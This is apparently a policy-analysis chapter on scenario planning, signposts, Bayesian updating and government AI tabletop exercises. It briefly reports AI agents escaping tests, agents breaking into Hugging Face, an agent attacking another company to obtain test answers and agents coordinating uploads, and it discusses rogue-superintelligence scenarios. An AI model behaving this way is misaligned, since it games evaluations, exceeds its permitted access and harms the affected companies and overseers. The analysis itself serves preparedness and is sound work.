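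Planners can use probabilities without relying on a single forecast. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, plotted foreign policy experts' predictions on a matrix of four possible worlds, so readers could see the alternatives alongside the opinions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios and link them to strategic choices. It warns against treating forecasts as "point estimates to optimize around".

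Robust decision making suggests going further and leaving the odds until the end. Planners first work out where the choice changes, and then ask only which side of that point they are on. With Race with backups added to the original table, and the remaining probability again split equally, the expected-value rule gives these answers:

| Chance that China is racing | Policy with the highest expected value |
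|---|---|
| Below 33% | Resilience |
| 33% to 78% | Race with backups |
| Above 78% | Race |

Two officials who put the chance at 40% and 75% disagree about China, but they don't have to settle that disagreement before buying the backups. This approach seems better than demanding a precise forecast or banning probabilities from the discussion. It won't always help, because the experts' estimates may fall on both sides of a threshold, and the thresholds move if the scores change.

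## Watching for signs that an assumption has failed

A government that chooses a policy today could make a better choice in a year, but only if somebody has been watching for the right evidence. Planners therefore choose signposts, or warning signs, in advance, and they can also decide then what they will do if one appears.

### What makes a good signpost

Dewar gives the example of a planned outdoor dinner. A morning forecast of evening rain is a good signpost because the host can see it, still has time to move the tables, and would be much less likely to see it before a dry evening. A signpost for an AI plan should also be observable, appear early enough to act on, and be much more likely if the assumption is failing than if it is holding.

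In the 1980s, Shell's planners found a signpost that passed all three tests, according to Peter Schwartz, who ran the company's scenario team. Shell was considering a huge platform for a North Sea gas field, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union, and prices could collapse if they dropped the limit. The planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up to the West, and listed people who might lead the change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev came to power and made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The appointment was public, and a leader who wanted no reform would probably have picked somebody else. However, Schwartz was describing his own team's success, and people tend to forget signposts that proved useless.

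Many obvious signposts for the stay-ahead plan fail one of the tests. A Chinese model that beats every American one would be clear evidence, but it would come too late. A speech by Xi Jinping about the importance of AI would be easy to observe, but he would probably give it whether or not China was racing.

### Signposts and triggers

A signpost is something planners watch, and a trigger is a level or event at which they have agreed to take a set action. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) lists four kinds of action that a trigger can set off: defending the plan without changing it, adjusting it, taking advantage of an opportunity, and reassessing the whole plan.

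For example, one signpost is the number of times AI agents escape from a test each year. A trigger based on it is the rule "If agents escape twice in twelve months, laboratories will suspend all tests with internet access until inspectors have approved the safeguards." This rule makes it harder for officials to argue that the second escape was a special case. But it also commits them to a pause even if both escapes turn out to be trivial, so the rule needs to define a serious escape.

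Some actions can't wait for a trigger. If planners would get a warning that an assumption was failing, they can wait, provided the warning would last longer than the action takes. If they would get no warning, they can wait only if the action would still work when started after the failure. Equipment for disconnecting data centres might take 18 months to install, and runaway agents could spread within hours, so a government that wants the equipment should order it now. Officials can write a new export rule in months, while China would need years to build new chip factories, so the rule can wait for a signpost.

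### Policies with a sell-by date

Haasnoot and colleagues developed their method for Dutch water managers, who have to plan a century ahead without knowing how far the sea will rise. Planners using it assume that most policies will eventually stop working, and prepare the next one in advance.

A policy reaches its adaptation tipping point when it no longer meets its objectives. The date when this happens, called its sell-by date, differs between scenarios. Planners estimate these dates, work out which policies could follow which, and draw the possible sequences like a metro map, where each line is a policy and the stations are places to change to another. They then pick a few preferred routes, choose the signposts and triggers that will keep them on course, and decide what to do now and what to postpone.

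For example, Haasnoot and colleagues planned the water supply from the IJsselmeer, a lake that large parts of the Netherlands rely on in dry periods. They estimated that the current policy would work for about 30 years, and that small improvements would add another ten. Raising the lake by 1.1 metres would work beyond 2100, but it would be expensive and damage wildlife, and it probably wouldn't be needed before 2080. For now, the government would only have to control building around the lake so that a later government could still raise it.

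People with different values preferred different routes across the map. Some wanted the government to control water levels, others wanted farmers to adapt to the environment, and a third group trusted markets and new technology. All three groups could accept using water more efficiently as the first step. American officials who disagree about China might likewise agree on what to do this year.

The method depends on a clear objective. When Haasnoot and colleagues allowed a water shortage once every ten years instead of once every hundred, the current policy lasted about 50 years instead of 30. They observe that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell when a policy has failed. "Stay ahead of China" has this problem because it doesn't specify how far ahead or at what.

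Here is how part of the stay-ahead plan might look with tipping points. The entries are illustrative.

| Policy | Tipping point | Successor | What to prepare now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Chinese factories supply most of the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories need | Compete to supply AI systems to other countries | Agreements with likely customers |
| Laboratories test their own models | Outsiders find serious failures that the laboratories missed | Government inspectors who can stop a test | Trained inspectors and a draft law |
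| Protection against foreign spies only | An insider or an AI agent causes a serious breach | Limits on every person and agent with access | Records of what staff and agents do |

The third policy reached its tipping point in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A government without a replacement policy ready would have had to design one during the crisis.

The trigger has to come before the tipping point, because the successor policy takes time to start. If inspectors need a year of training and self-testing could fail by the end of 2028, the government has to start hiring by the end of 2027. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) also includes "opportunity tipping points", at which a better policy becomes available. Developing a reliable way to check how a data centre uses its chips would be one, since it could make it possible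 to verify a pause with China.

### How far one event should change a belief

Suppose officials think there is a 70% chance (an invented figure) that China is racing to build the most capable AI. They are watching to see whether Beijing sets up a working incident channel with Washington, as the two governments agreed to do in September, and whether it opens its largest data centres to foreign inspectors.

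Officials need to estimate how likely each event is if China is racing and how likely it is if China is not. They can then update their belief with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(event if racing) ÷ P(event if not racing)

A 70% chance that China is racing is the same as odds of 7 to 3. If there is a 30% chance that a racing China would set up the channel, and a 50% chance that a China that wasn't racing would, then seeing the channel set up changes the odds to 7 × 0.3 to 3 × 0.5, or 2.1 to 1.5, which is a probability of about 58%. The table gives the result for each event, starting from 70% each time.

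| What officials observe | Probability if China is racing | Probability if it is not | New belief that China is racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing sets up the channel | 30% | 50% | 58% |
| Beijing does not set it up | 70% | 50% | 77% |
| Beijing allows inspections | 2% | 20% | 19% |
| Beijing does not allow them | 98% | 80% | 74% |

In the earlier score table, Race had the highest expected value only when the chance that China was racing was above about 47%. The incident channel leaves the belief above that threshold, so the policy stays the same, while inspections bring the belief far below it. Starting from 70%, a single event brings the belief below the threshold only if the event is at least 2.7 times as likely when China is not racing as when it is.

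The threshold assumes that the other two scenarios share the remaining probability equally, which is convenient but doubtful here because inspections would be much stronger evidence of a cooperative China than of an unexpected actor. If the cooperative scenario had a 61% probability and the unexpected actor 20%, Deal would have the highest expected value instead of Resilience.

If both events happened and each provided separate evidence, the same rule would lower the belief from 70% to 12%. But a government willing to admit inspectors would probably also answer a hotline, so the hotline would add little evidence once the inspectors had arrived. Officials who treat ten friendly gestures from one summit as ten independent pieces of evidence will become far too confident.

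### Candidate signposts for AI

The next table lists some things that officials could watch for the stay-ahead plan, along with the assumptions they test.

| What to watch | Assumption it tests | What would weaken the assumption | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and training investment | China is racing | Chinese laboratories move their best chips from training to everyday use | Outsiders can rarely see how a laboratory uses its chips |
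| Speed of replication | A chip shortage holds Chinese laboratories back | They match American models faster with each release | The gap depends on the measure |
| Conduct in negotiations | China is racing | Beijing accepts limits that would slow its own laboratories | Promises are cheap until someone can check them |
| Incident reports | Rival states are the main threat, and developers can keep control | Insiders or AI agents cause more of the serious incidents | Better reporting can look like more incidents |

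Training investment may be the most informative of these, but it is hard to observe even in the United States. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives as its best guess that no leading company had completed a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, released a year earlier. It calls the uncertainty extremely wide because companies reveal so little.

Estimates of replication speed also differ. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on the future of AI, puts two Chinese models about three to six months behind the best closed ones. It therefore marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage. The AI Futures Project cites a gap of about seven months on an index that combines many benchmarks. Planners who switched from one measure to the other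 could mistake the difference between them for a change in the gap.

How quickly Chinese labs replicate American advances is better evidence about how long an American lead would last than about what the Chinese government wants, because a lab that follows quickly may be good at copying rather than racing.

### Choosing signposts with conditional forecasts

Planners could watch for hundreds of signs. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for finding the most useful ones, which it calls conditional trees. An expert starts with an important outcome that may be decades away, names earlier events that would make it more or less likely, and, for each event, estimates the probability of the outcome if that event happens.

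*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, for about an hour each. The interviewees suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would considerably change their estimate of the risk. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimates of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

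The researchers used the responses to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from its answer. A question about an event with huge consequences has a low value if the event almost certainly won't happen. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The website questions were selected for their popularity, so the comparison doesn't show that interviews would beat a serious attempt to choose signposts by another method.

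Even the top question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, would resolve only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. A yes would also come too late for anyone hoping to prevent those deaths, so planners need to check separately that an informative event comes early enough to act on.

Another reason for caution is that the study had only eight participants. They made difficult estimates, often in under a minute, and reported how they expected to change their minds, which may differ from how they actually will. The method was also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative events, along with the chance of extinction if each does or doesn't happen.

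Experts in the study cared more than superforecasters about whether developers had made AI safe, while both groups cared about concrete harm. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split, in which sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger and were rarely persuaded by theory. A government with both kinds of adviser should include signposts that each would accept, and ask both to commit to them before the evidence comes in.

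Measuring the value of information by how far it moves belief also leaves out what the government would do with the answer. In the China example, officials can expect news about the incident channel to move their belief by 8.4 percentage points on average, counting both possible answers, and news about inspections to move it by 7.6. The channel is slightly more informative by this measure because it is much more likely to happen. But neither answer about the channel would change the policy, whereas inspections would.

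### Grading AI 2027

A published scenario can serve as a set of signposts if it is specific enough. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) includes many dates and numbers so that people can later judge who was right. The AI Futures Project has since graded the scenario twice. Its method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then speed up or slow down the forecast.

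In February 2026 the project estimated that the measures it could quantify were progressing at about 65% of the story's pace. The best AI score on a well-known software engineering test was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% depends on how the project combined its results. The average of all 15 individual predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown roughly as expected, so the project averaged by category to keep that one subject from dominating. This is reasonable, but someone arguing that AI was on schedule could also reasonably have averaged the individual predictions.

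By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%. Progress may have sped up, but the AI Futures Project had also dropped some old predictions and changed how it measured how much AI helps researchers. It had already revised the starting point for that measure, because new evidence suggested that AI had been less helpful in early 2025 than it first thought. In a reply to a reader, the project accepted that this revision arguably made the grade too harsh. The two estimates are therefore weak evidence that progress sped up.

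The story's predictions about China are its most useful part for the stay-ahead plan. In the story, the Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and builds a secure zone for it at a nuclear power plant. A single group of laboratories gets almost half of the country's AI computing power and more than 80% of new chips. These would be very good signposts of a state-led race, since a government that wasn't racing would have little reason to do any of this.

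In August the project concluded that this had probably not happened, because its members would probably have heard about it. They added that they are not experts on China, and they didn't grade the prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing power because they had too little data. The absence of news is modest evidence against an open national programme but very little evidence against a secret one.

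### How monitoring fails

A rival that knows which signs Washington is watching can fake them. Suppose a racing China could show inspectors a few harmless data centres and hide the rest, and that this raises the probability that it would allow inspections from 2% to 15%. If China then allowed inspections, the estimated probability that it is racing would fall only from 70% to 64%. In this example, once a racing China is more than 7.5% likely to allow inspections, its agreement to them can no longer change the policy. It is therefore better to rely on signs that are hard to fake, such as moving thousands of chips out of training, and to keep some signposts secret.

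When a trigger for revisiting a policy is met, officials who have defended that policy for two years will be tempted to decide that the trigger was too sensitive. Sometimes they will be right, for example when new evidence shows that the starting point was wrong. Publishing the trigger's wording and deadline in advance, and having somebody else do the grading, makes it easier to tell honest changes from convenient ones. The grader still has to make choices, such as how to count partial successes. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, got 48% of 69 forecasts right if only complete successes count, or 57% if partial successes earn half a point.

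Several scenarios can predict the same early events. The two endings of AI 2027, a race and a slowdown, start from roughly the same premises, so events before they divide can't show which ending is coming. The AI Futures Project also expects that it will be hard to know by the end of 2026 whether AI will start to improve itself rapidly in 2027. Planners should look for the first event that the scenarios disagree about. If that event would come too late to act on, they need to hedge in advance.

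Real trends are also noisy. Dutch water managers would like to know early whether climate change is making floods worse, but river levels vary so much from year to year that finding out could take decades. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest relying more on slow, steady changes such as sea level and land use. A count of serious AI incidents has the same problem, since two in one year and none in the next may not indicate a trend. The number of AI agents with access to important systems would be a steadier measure of exposure.

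### Looking for what nobody listed

Planners can't set signposts for an actor they never thought of. In early 2026, probably nobody was watching for an AI agent that would attack another company to find the answers to a test it was taking. Incident reports can help because people can write them knowing only that something went wrong, without knowing which scenario it belongs to.

American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA in confidence since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if they report promptly. AI laboratories could have a similar arrangement for reporting agents that break out of a test or use a password they shouldn't have. Without some protection, a company has good reason to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure that caused no visible harm, but too much protection could let it use a report to escape responsibility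 for a harmful one.

Somebody also has to read the reports. In an anomaly review, a small group regularly looks at observations that fit none of the scenarios and asks what could explain them. In the early 1980s, NASA satellites recorded very low ozone over Antarctica, but the agency's software flagged the readings as possible errors, and British scientists using ground instruments announced the ozone hole first, in 1985. OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity in June 2026 and let the tests continue. A reviewer who compared that activity with the note in which an agent asked others to upload a file might have wondered what the agents were doing together.

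Two clues are easier to connect after an attack than to pick out of thousands of harmless oddities beforehand. A review group could take the five strangest reports each month, assign each one to a named person to explain, and record why it dropped the others. If the same oddity appeared three months later at a different laboratory, the group would at least know it had come up before.

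## How governments use scenario sets and exercises

Governments have applied these methods to AI in two main ways. Some publish a scenario set and ask officials to test their plans against it. Others give officials an invented crisis and ask what they would recommend. Both methods help only if someone changes a plan afterwards.

### From a published set to a changed plan

The UK's Government Office for Science wrote its June 2026 scenarios for every department, so they contain little detail about any particular public service. It asks each policy team to add that detail by considering, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" The team can then write shorter stories about its own work and use them to stress-test a policy, write contingency plans or choose early warning signs.

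Here is an invented example. The department that pays unemployment benefits plans to replace most of its telephone staff with AI agents by 2028, on a ten-year contract with a start-up. Its policy team takes the plan through the five scenarios:

| Scenario | What it could mean for the helpline |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | A market crash in 2028 bankrupts the start-up, and the agents still need help with difficult calls. |
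| Open Frontier | Cheap open-weight models make the contract look expensive, and fraudsters use similar models to pose as claimants. |
| Augmented Growth | The agents work well, but people still approve most decisions, so the department saves less than it hoped. |
| Transformation Economy | Unemployment surges, and far more people call just after the department has dismissed its staff. |
| Take-Off | An agent that can make payments may be pursuing goals of its own. |

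The plan has problems in all five scenarios, for different reasons. A three-year contract that lets the department change supplier would help in the first two. Keeping some trained staff would help in Slow Burn and Transformation Economy. Not letting AI agents approve payments alone would limit the damage in Open Frontier and Take-Off. The team could also write a contingency plan for a surge in calls, and start it if new claims from office workers rise three months in a row. It should add at least one scenario, such as a faulty update that stops every agent on the same morning, because none of the five is mainly about an accident.

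Like the 2023 set, the scenarios leave out new UK policies. If Transformation Economy already included a British programme to retrain office workers, officials couldn't use it to judge whether such a programme was worth the money. The omission also makes some of the scenarios less believable, since ministers would probably intervene as unemployment rose to recession levels. The Government Office for Science also acknowledges that public trust could be one of the biggest influences on how much people use AI, particularly if distrust leads to major government intervention. A backlash that forced ministers to ban AI from benefits work would end the helpline plan, but the team would have to write that scenario itself.

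In the foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes that departments have used the earlier 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI. She doesn't give an example of a policy that changed. Her statement is good evidence that officials use the scenarios, but it doesn't show whether any of them did what the helpline team does here.

### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

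On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry met in Ottawa for a full-day workshop. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the workshop's design and the recommendations.

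The organisers used three factors: how fast AI improves (five outcomes), whether people can control it (two) and how many developers are at the frontier (three). These give 30 combinations, from which they chose five scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | What has happened by 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is barely better than today's, but more reliable and very widely used | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
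| Precarious Precipice | AI beats people at many tasks and may be one breakthrough from AGI | Accidents, and people gradually losing their say in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more developers control superintelligent systems | A sudden, catastrophic war |
| Hyperpower | One developer controls the only superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control the superintelligence | Human extinction |

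Cass-Beggs and da Mota preferred extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They also included controllable superintelligence, which they consider highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. In their account, it leads to war or tyranny. Such a scenario is worth including because people who rely on an assumption should see what follows if it holds.

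Their reason for leaving out AGI is more doubtful. They expect AGI to turn into superintelligence almost immediately, because many copies of it would work at high speed, so they skipped scenarios in which it has only just arrived. If they are wrong, governments could spend years with AI that matches people but doesn't far surpass them, and the workshop would have given officials little practice for that.

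The main recommendation is that governments start preparing now for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance would be too large to ignore, given what is at stake. Participants also suggested that governments limit the use of AI in decisions such as launching nuclear missiles, that the leading AI powers negotiate arms control, and that safeguards be built to prevent any chief executive, politician or country from seizing control of the most powerful systems. They wanted governments to prevent anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. If the United States and China won't cooperate, other countries should lay the foundations for an agreement that the two could join later, and Canada could start that work.

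International cooperation appears among the responses to all five scenarios, even AI Stall, where it takes the form of rules on autonomous weapons. This suggests that cooperation is a no-regret action, and the case for it may well be right, but the workshop adds little independent support. Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030, and the think tank's Global AI Risks Initiative, which ran the workshop, exists to advance international governance of AI. Different organisers might have chosen scenarios that favoured another policy.

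The set does a good job of varying who might pose the main threat. In Hyperpower, for example, the only superintelligence could belong to an American company, the Chinese government or an international body. For Rogue ASI, Cass-Beggs and da Mota tell officials to stop thinking of AI only as a tool that an enemy might use, because "the AI is the enemy." The scenarios vary the number of developers but not what each one wants, so this set also omits a China that chooses not to race.

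### RAND's two-hour crises

Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift are all part of RAND's Day After AGI programme. Rich Girven of RAND reports that the team ran 52 exercises based on nine scenarios in about a year, probably up to October 2025, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. That is roughly six runs of each scenario and, at two hours per exercise, about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later count of "hundreds" of simulations.

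As in Robot Insurgency, the players form the US president's Principals Committee. They work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss options their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president. RAND designs each scenario to be both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI, so players must handle the emergency while considering what it implies about the future.

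European governments have also tried the format. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing a crisis that involved AI. These officials might have to advise a minister in a real crisis, whereas most of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts.

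#### From discussion to a list

Girven writes that the aim is to identify the decisions, capabilities and playbooks that governments might need. Two Moonshots shows how these three differ. The decision is whether to support the American company before anyone has checked its claim to have AGI. The capability needed to check it is a team that can test the model quickly and whose findings people will believe. A playbook would specify who calls the company, how soon the testers get access, and what the president can promise in the meantime.

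The needs that came up repeatedly in the six runs of Two Moonshots were credible technical checks, ways of working with leading AI companies, rapid analysis of AI threats, and the ability to act within a very short time. Repetition makes such a list more convincing, since a single group might ask for testers only because one player is an engineer. But all six groups faced the same story, and almost anyone given a story built on an unverified claim will want to verify the claim. A need that also comes up in cyberattack and pandemic scenarios, as early warning might, is a better candidate for funding.

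The lists also don't include costs, and players who want a testing team don't have to say which other team should lose its budget. Officials therefore still need a spending limit like the one Davis built into capabilities-based planning.

#### Will governments make AI policy in crises?

Two Moonshots, led by Joel Predd, starts each exercise with an emergency. This design makes most sense if governments will make much of their AI policy in a crisis, when leaders are paying attention and will consider measures they had previously rejected. If so, officials should decide beforehand what they want, because they won't have time to work it out once the crisis starts.

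Governments sometimes make policy quickly after a crisis. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001, and the law included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. But the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 without a comparable emergency, and the European Union spent more than three years on its AI Act. Responding to crises is therefore one way governments make AI policy, and perhaps the one for which they are least prepared.

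A crisis exercise also favours hedging actions over shaping actions. Players cannot negotiate an inspection treaty or build a chip factory in the hours after an attack, so they ask for faster detection, better communications and clearer authority, which are mostly hedging actions. Shaping actions, which might have prevented the crisis, had to start years earlier. RAND could test shaping actions more fairly by adding a second session, set three years before the crisis, in which the same players decide what to do with what they have learned.

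The programme also varies which country is ahead. An American company appears to lead in Two Moonshots, while China has the advantage in Cyber Surprise. Comparing the two could help test whether the leading country sees little reason to pause, as happened in the AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" game. American players who reject a deal when they are ahead might want one when they are behind, or they might demand a crash programme instead. But the two scenarios also differ in other ways, so RAND would need to run two versions of one scenario, changing only which country leads, to isolate that effect.

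### Playing the companies as well as the states

Players in RAND's exercises all advise the same president, but they compete with each other in Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Britain and the United States developed from 2018 onwards. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

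Four teams play, typically as the United States, China and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on others. The teams commit to their choices without knowing the others' choices, and can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice, taking account of each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, another roll helps determine whether it is safe.

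The facilitators identified twelve recurring patterns. Teams stole models and research secrets from each other. American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing, and in quite a few games the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, somebody usually broke it. In almost every game the facilitator offered the leading team the chance to delay deployment, but immediate safety concerns never led a team to do so. Games tended to go better when players paused earlier, before anyone had reached AGI.

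The rules partly explain some of these patterns. Governments in the game were slow and reactive, for example, but the designers had deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. The players' refusal to delay is more informative, because they were free to choose otherwise and many already knew about the risks. But the game has victory conditions, and people who have spent four hours trying to win may not want to stop on the last turn.

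Players who represented the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those who represented the American one. The facilitators became more willing to accept China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. The players came mainly from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles, so their behavior is weak evidence about the Chinese government and better evidence that Western players can imagine a cautious China when they play those roles.

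The game is less useful for finding an unexpected main threat. No team plays criminals or insiders, and start-ups appear only as occasional shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that start-ups have led much of the real progress. Early tests suggested that players without advanced AI research had few options and rarely changed the outcome. That may be true in a race to build the most advanced AI, but a criminal group can cause a disaster using a model that someone else built.

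Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their impressions are not independent. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. About half the games took place in the UK, and word of mouth brought in many people who were already interested in AI risk. AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities arranged games, but the paper's breakdown has no category for governments, although it lists three games under "other". The patterns are therefore good suggestions for what a government might test with its own officials, but they are much weaker evidence of how those officials would behave.

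### How the Pentagon's scenarios lost their influence

A government can write good scenarios, keep them up to date for years and still ignore them when it makes a major decision. Michael Fitzsimmons, who had worked on the Pentagon's scenarios as an official and a consultant, describes how this happened in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon*, a 2019 study for the U.S. Army War College.

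Before 2002, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines each used their own scenarios and data to justify their equipment requests. The Pentagon then set up a joint process to give everyone the same starting point, cover a wider range of wars and involve senior leaders in choosing the scenarios. These were sensible aims, but the process needed many offices to agree.

Planners tended to reach agreement by avoiding difficult choices. If the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, the planners gave part of it to each. If a swarm of drones looked like the best way to attack a target but existing doctrine didn't cover swarms, they chose another method. The managers insisted that the scenarios were only starting points, but the services fought over each assumption as if it were final. The assumptions often did become final, because writing scenarios and gathering data took so much effort that too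 little was left for analysis.

Fitzsimmons reports that many people thought the services used complicated scenario analysis to justify programmes they already wanted. His own main finding is that the scenarios had little influence on senior leaders' strategy. He thinks they were more useful for narrower decisions, such as what a particular weapon needs to do.

The best test came in 2011, when President Barack Obama told the Pentagon to find another $400 billion in savings over ten years and Congress then required slightly more. Leaders had to decide which missions the country could still afford, the kind of decision the scenarios were meant to inform. The Joint Staff and the Pentagon's cost assessment office had both helped produce the scenarios, but each based its analysis on current war plans and operations instead. When the department's leaders finally met for a tabletop war game, their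 staff drew its scenarios from several sources, only one of which was the official set. By early 2018, one official told Fitzsimmons, the process had "completely unraveled".

Fitzsimmons blames the way large organisations make decisions more than the quality of the scenarios. A defence secretary deals with current operations every day but sees planning scenarios only a few times a year, so he naturally thinks about the future in terms of the present. Detailed scenarios also take too long to produce and are too complicated for a meeting of two dozen leaders. Fitzsimmons would keep a set of detailed, jointly agreed scenarios for decisions about equipment. For strategy, staff would adapt those scenarios or invent new ones as questions came up, without needing approval from other offices.

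His evidence comes from documents, his own experience and interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials. It can't show what the Pentagon would have decided without scenarios. But two of the offices responsible for the scenarios chose not to use them, which is hard to explain away.

### Do AI exercises face the same pressure?

RAND's AI exercises avoid some of the Pentagon's problems. They are short, a group can run one without preparation, and no military service loses money because of the outcome. In these respects they resemble the quick scenarios that Fitzsimmons recommends for strategy.

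The UK scenarios are closer to the Pentagon's original plan. McLean hopes departments will use them as a "shared baseline", which would make their plans easier to compare. If the finance ministry assumes that AI will destroy millions of jobs while the education ministry assumes that it will create them, their policies may work against each other. But every department also has a reason to influence a shared baseline. A department with a large AI contract might object to a future in which the contract fails, and officials could settle the argument by making that future a little milder. The Government Office for Science revised its factors after peer review and added Augmented Growth for balance. There were good reasons for both changes, and neither is evidence that a department was protecting a programme.

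Departments will probably lobby harder to change a scenario set if it affects decisions, especially how much money each of them gets. Governments can reduce this problem by letting departments correct facts but not veto scenarios, and by publishing any objections alongside the set.

Exercises that outsiders design face a different pressure, because their designers usually care about AI risk. One declared purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic dangers. Philanthropic gifts partly fund RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which runs the Day After exercises, although RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Even if nobody interferes, designers who worry about runaway agents will tend to write exercises in which the agents really have run away.

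Exercises could include some false alarms as a simple check. In one version of Two Moonshots, for example, the president could promise the company money and electricity before its claim turns out to be wrong. Players would then learn the consequences of overreacting, and the designers would learn whether their favourite recommendations still look sensible when the danger isn't real.

### Tracing a changed decision

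The evidence on whether AI scenarios and exercises have changed policy is mostly indirect. McLean reports that departments use the UK set, RAND counts exercises and player hours, and the Ottawa workshop produced recommendations for governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe their game can change what players think about AI, but this is their impression from running it, and a separate study using surveys and interviews was still under way in 2024. None of these sources identifies a government decision that a scenario or exercise changed.

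A government may adopt a policy that matches an exercise's recommendation for unrelated reasons. The US-China incident channel resembles the private line to Beijing that players in Robot Insurgency wanted. But Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so officials could easily have had the idea without an AI exercise. To claim the channel as a success, RAND would need evidence of influence, such as an official who took part and then proposed the channel, or a briefing paper that cites the exercise.

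Governments could collect better evidence with little effort by writing down the plan before the exercise and comparing it with the plan in place a year later. The benefits department in the earlier example would keep its draft of the ten-year contract, record that it had decided to ask for three years because of the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, and name the official responsible for the change. If it then signed for ten years, the file would show who had overruled the team and why.

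## Evidence on whether scenario planning improves decisions

Supporters of scenario planning claim that it broadens people's thinking, improves their choices, and prepares institutions for actors nobody expected. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, a review of research on the method, lists claimed benefits such as challenging managers' fixed ideas and helping them find better options. Each claim needs different evidence. Asking people for estimates before and after they read scenarios can show whether their thinking changed. To show that their choices improved, researchers also need a comparison group and an agreed measure of a good choice. The claim about institutions is the hardest to test because the institution has to face a real surprise or a realistic simulation of one.

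### Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

People tend to be too sure of their forecasts. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure will contain next year's share price, the price should fall inside nine out of ten of those ranges. According to *Unpacking the Future*, such ranges are likely to capture only 50–60% of outcomes. If scenarios broaden thinking, people who use them should give wider ranges.

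Paul Schoemaker published two experiments on this question in 1993. According to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), his MBA students estimated ranges for figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, and widened them after using scenarios. He had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges on a second attempt anyway. Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group in 1996 and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates made 50-year forecasts of things like world population and Chicago's murder rate, and those who read scenarios were more confident than those who didn't.

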